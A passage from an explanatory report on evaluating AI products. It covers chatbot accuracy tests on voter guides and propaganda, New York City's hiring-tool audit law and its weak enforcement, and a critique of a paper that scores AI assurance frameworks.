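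In another test, two Washington Post reporters asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every US county. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, found that a collection of more than 3,000 guides included invented races and candidates who were not on the ballot. OpenAI and Anthropic had both formed and publicised partnerships to supply their chatbots with trusted election information, but these did not prevent significant errors. Buyers still have to test the accuracy of a chatbot's answers even when its vendor has announced a good data source.

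Chatbots did better on foreign propaganda than in the voting tests. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Popular chatbots mostly rejected false stories spread by foreign states, and they exposed users to fewer falsehoods than ordinary search engines did. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than either, though they still rejected most of the falsehoods. The questions may explain the difference from the voting tests. Journalists and fact-checkers tend to debunk a prominent false story in many places, whereas the deadline for a postal ballot may appear on only one county's website. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that such rules differ between states and counties and change with every election. An airline's refund rules are more like postal-ballot deadlines,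 so the airline would learn little from a vendor's good result on well-known facts.

### When the law requires an audit

New York City has required independent audits of some AI products since July 2023. Local Law 144 applies to employers that use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote in the city. They must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias at least once a year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

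The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is the rate at which a tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability. It sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool after publishing a poor result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

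For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist an employer's judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it. The researchers called this "null compliance".

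The city's enforcement did not resolve the uncertainty. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible city department relied mainly on complaints to identify violations and had received only two in two years. The city's helpline misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls about such tools. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

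The two reviews differed by a factor of 17 on the same evidence, a larger gap than in any of the product tests. The city had required audits without a reliable way to find out who needed one. Complaints were a poor substitute, because a rejected applicant rarely knows that software ranked her. If employers had to register covered tools before using them, outsiders could at least count the missing audits.

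### Ten instruments, scored by advocates of certification

The Digital Trust Council's paper on the AI trust gap, from July 2026, asks whether existing frameworks give buyers what they need. Papakonstantinou and colleagues chose ten instruments, each to represent a different type, and scored them as strong, partial or none on several criteria:

- *impact*, or evidence of real benefit to the people affected
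- *measurement* and *assurance*, or whether the instrument measures something and whether anyone verifies it
- *lifecycle*, or coverage from design through to use
- *market signal*, or a result that buyers can recognise and compare
- *credibility*, and *legitimacy*, or whether affected people have a say

The table lists only the highest and lowest scores. Each instrument scored "partial" on the remaining criteria.

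| Instrument | Criteria scored "strong" | Criteria scored "none" |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation and assessment tools | Measurement, credibility, legitimacy | Market signal |
| OECD principles and guidance | Credibility | Market signal |
| NIST risk framework | Measurement, lifecycle, credibility | Market signal |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Assurance, lifecycle, credibility | No criterion |
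| ISO/IEC 42001 | Assurance, lifecycle, credibility | Impact, market signal |
| HELM Safety benchmark | Measurement | Impact, market signal, legitimacy |
| Canada's impact assessment | Measurement, credibility | No criterion |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Measurement, assurance, credibility | No criterion |
| Digital Trust Label | Measurement, assurance, market signal, credibility | No criterion |
| Companies' own toolkits | Measurement | Assurance, market signal, legitimacy |

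No instrument scores "strong" on impact. A vendor can hold an ISO certificate, satisfy the AI Act and follow NIST's framework, and still sell a product that helps nobody. The bottom row also fits the cases of Pieces and Workado. Companies have good tools for measuring their products, but those tools include no outside check on the results that companies choose to advertise.

The paper's text mentions eight scoring criteria, but its table has seven. It uses a single product, Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox, to represent all companies' toolkits. The choice of criteria also favours the paper's case for certification, because one criterion is whether an instrument produces a signal that buyers recognise, which is the main purpose of a label. The Digital Trust Label, a Swiss scheme, comes first with four "strong" scores, but without that criterion it ties with five other instruments at three.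 Papakonstantinou and colleagues do not endorse a particular scheme, but the organisation that published the paper advocates certification, so the scores are better read as an argument than as a neutral ranking.

The paper's best evidence that certification can work is SOC 2. These security reports became a normal condition of sale because large customers began to require them from suppliers, without any law making companies obtain them. The same could happen with AI, and Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 to pilot independent organisations that verify AI systems. But buyers have to care enough to ask, and the paper concedes that many choose by price, convenience or brand. It proposes building certificates into purchasing rules, insurance and regulation. New York's experience suggests that someone would also have to check that the certificates exist and are meaningful.

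Measuring benefit is the most useful part of the proposal and the hardest to certify. For the airline, it would mean finding out whether customers entitled to a refund get one more often with the assistant than without it. That requires a comparison group, such as customers who reach staff directly, which an assessor could not get from reading only the assistant's answers.

### Evidence by principle

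What vendors and outsiders can each establish differs by principle, and some questions remain open under all five.

| Principle | What vendor evidence can show | What independent evidence can show | What neither now shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Error rates in real use, from complete logs | Whether an advertised rate holds for a random sample or new questions | How many people lose money or miss a deadline because of a wrong answer |
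| Safety | Roughly how often rare dangers arise in private conversations | How the product handles known dangers and deliberate attacks | How many harmful replies get past the filters in ordinary use |
| Transparency | What data the developer used and how it made decisions | Whether notices and documents exist, and whether the product behaves as they describe | Whether summaries of training data are complete, and whether a model's written reasoning gives the real cause of its answer |
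| Empowerment | How much work people finish, and how their use changes over months | Whether people learn, and how often they follow wrong advice in an experiment | Whether skills survive years of use, and what happens to staff who leave |
| Sustainability | Energy use per request | Whether a company's overall emissions accounts contain obvious errors | The full emissions of one conversation, including a share of training and hardware |
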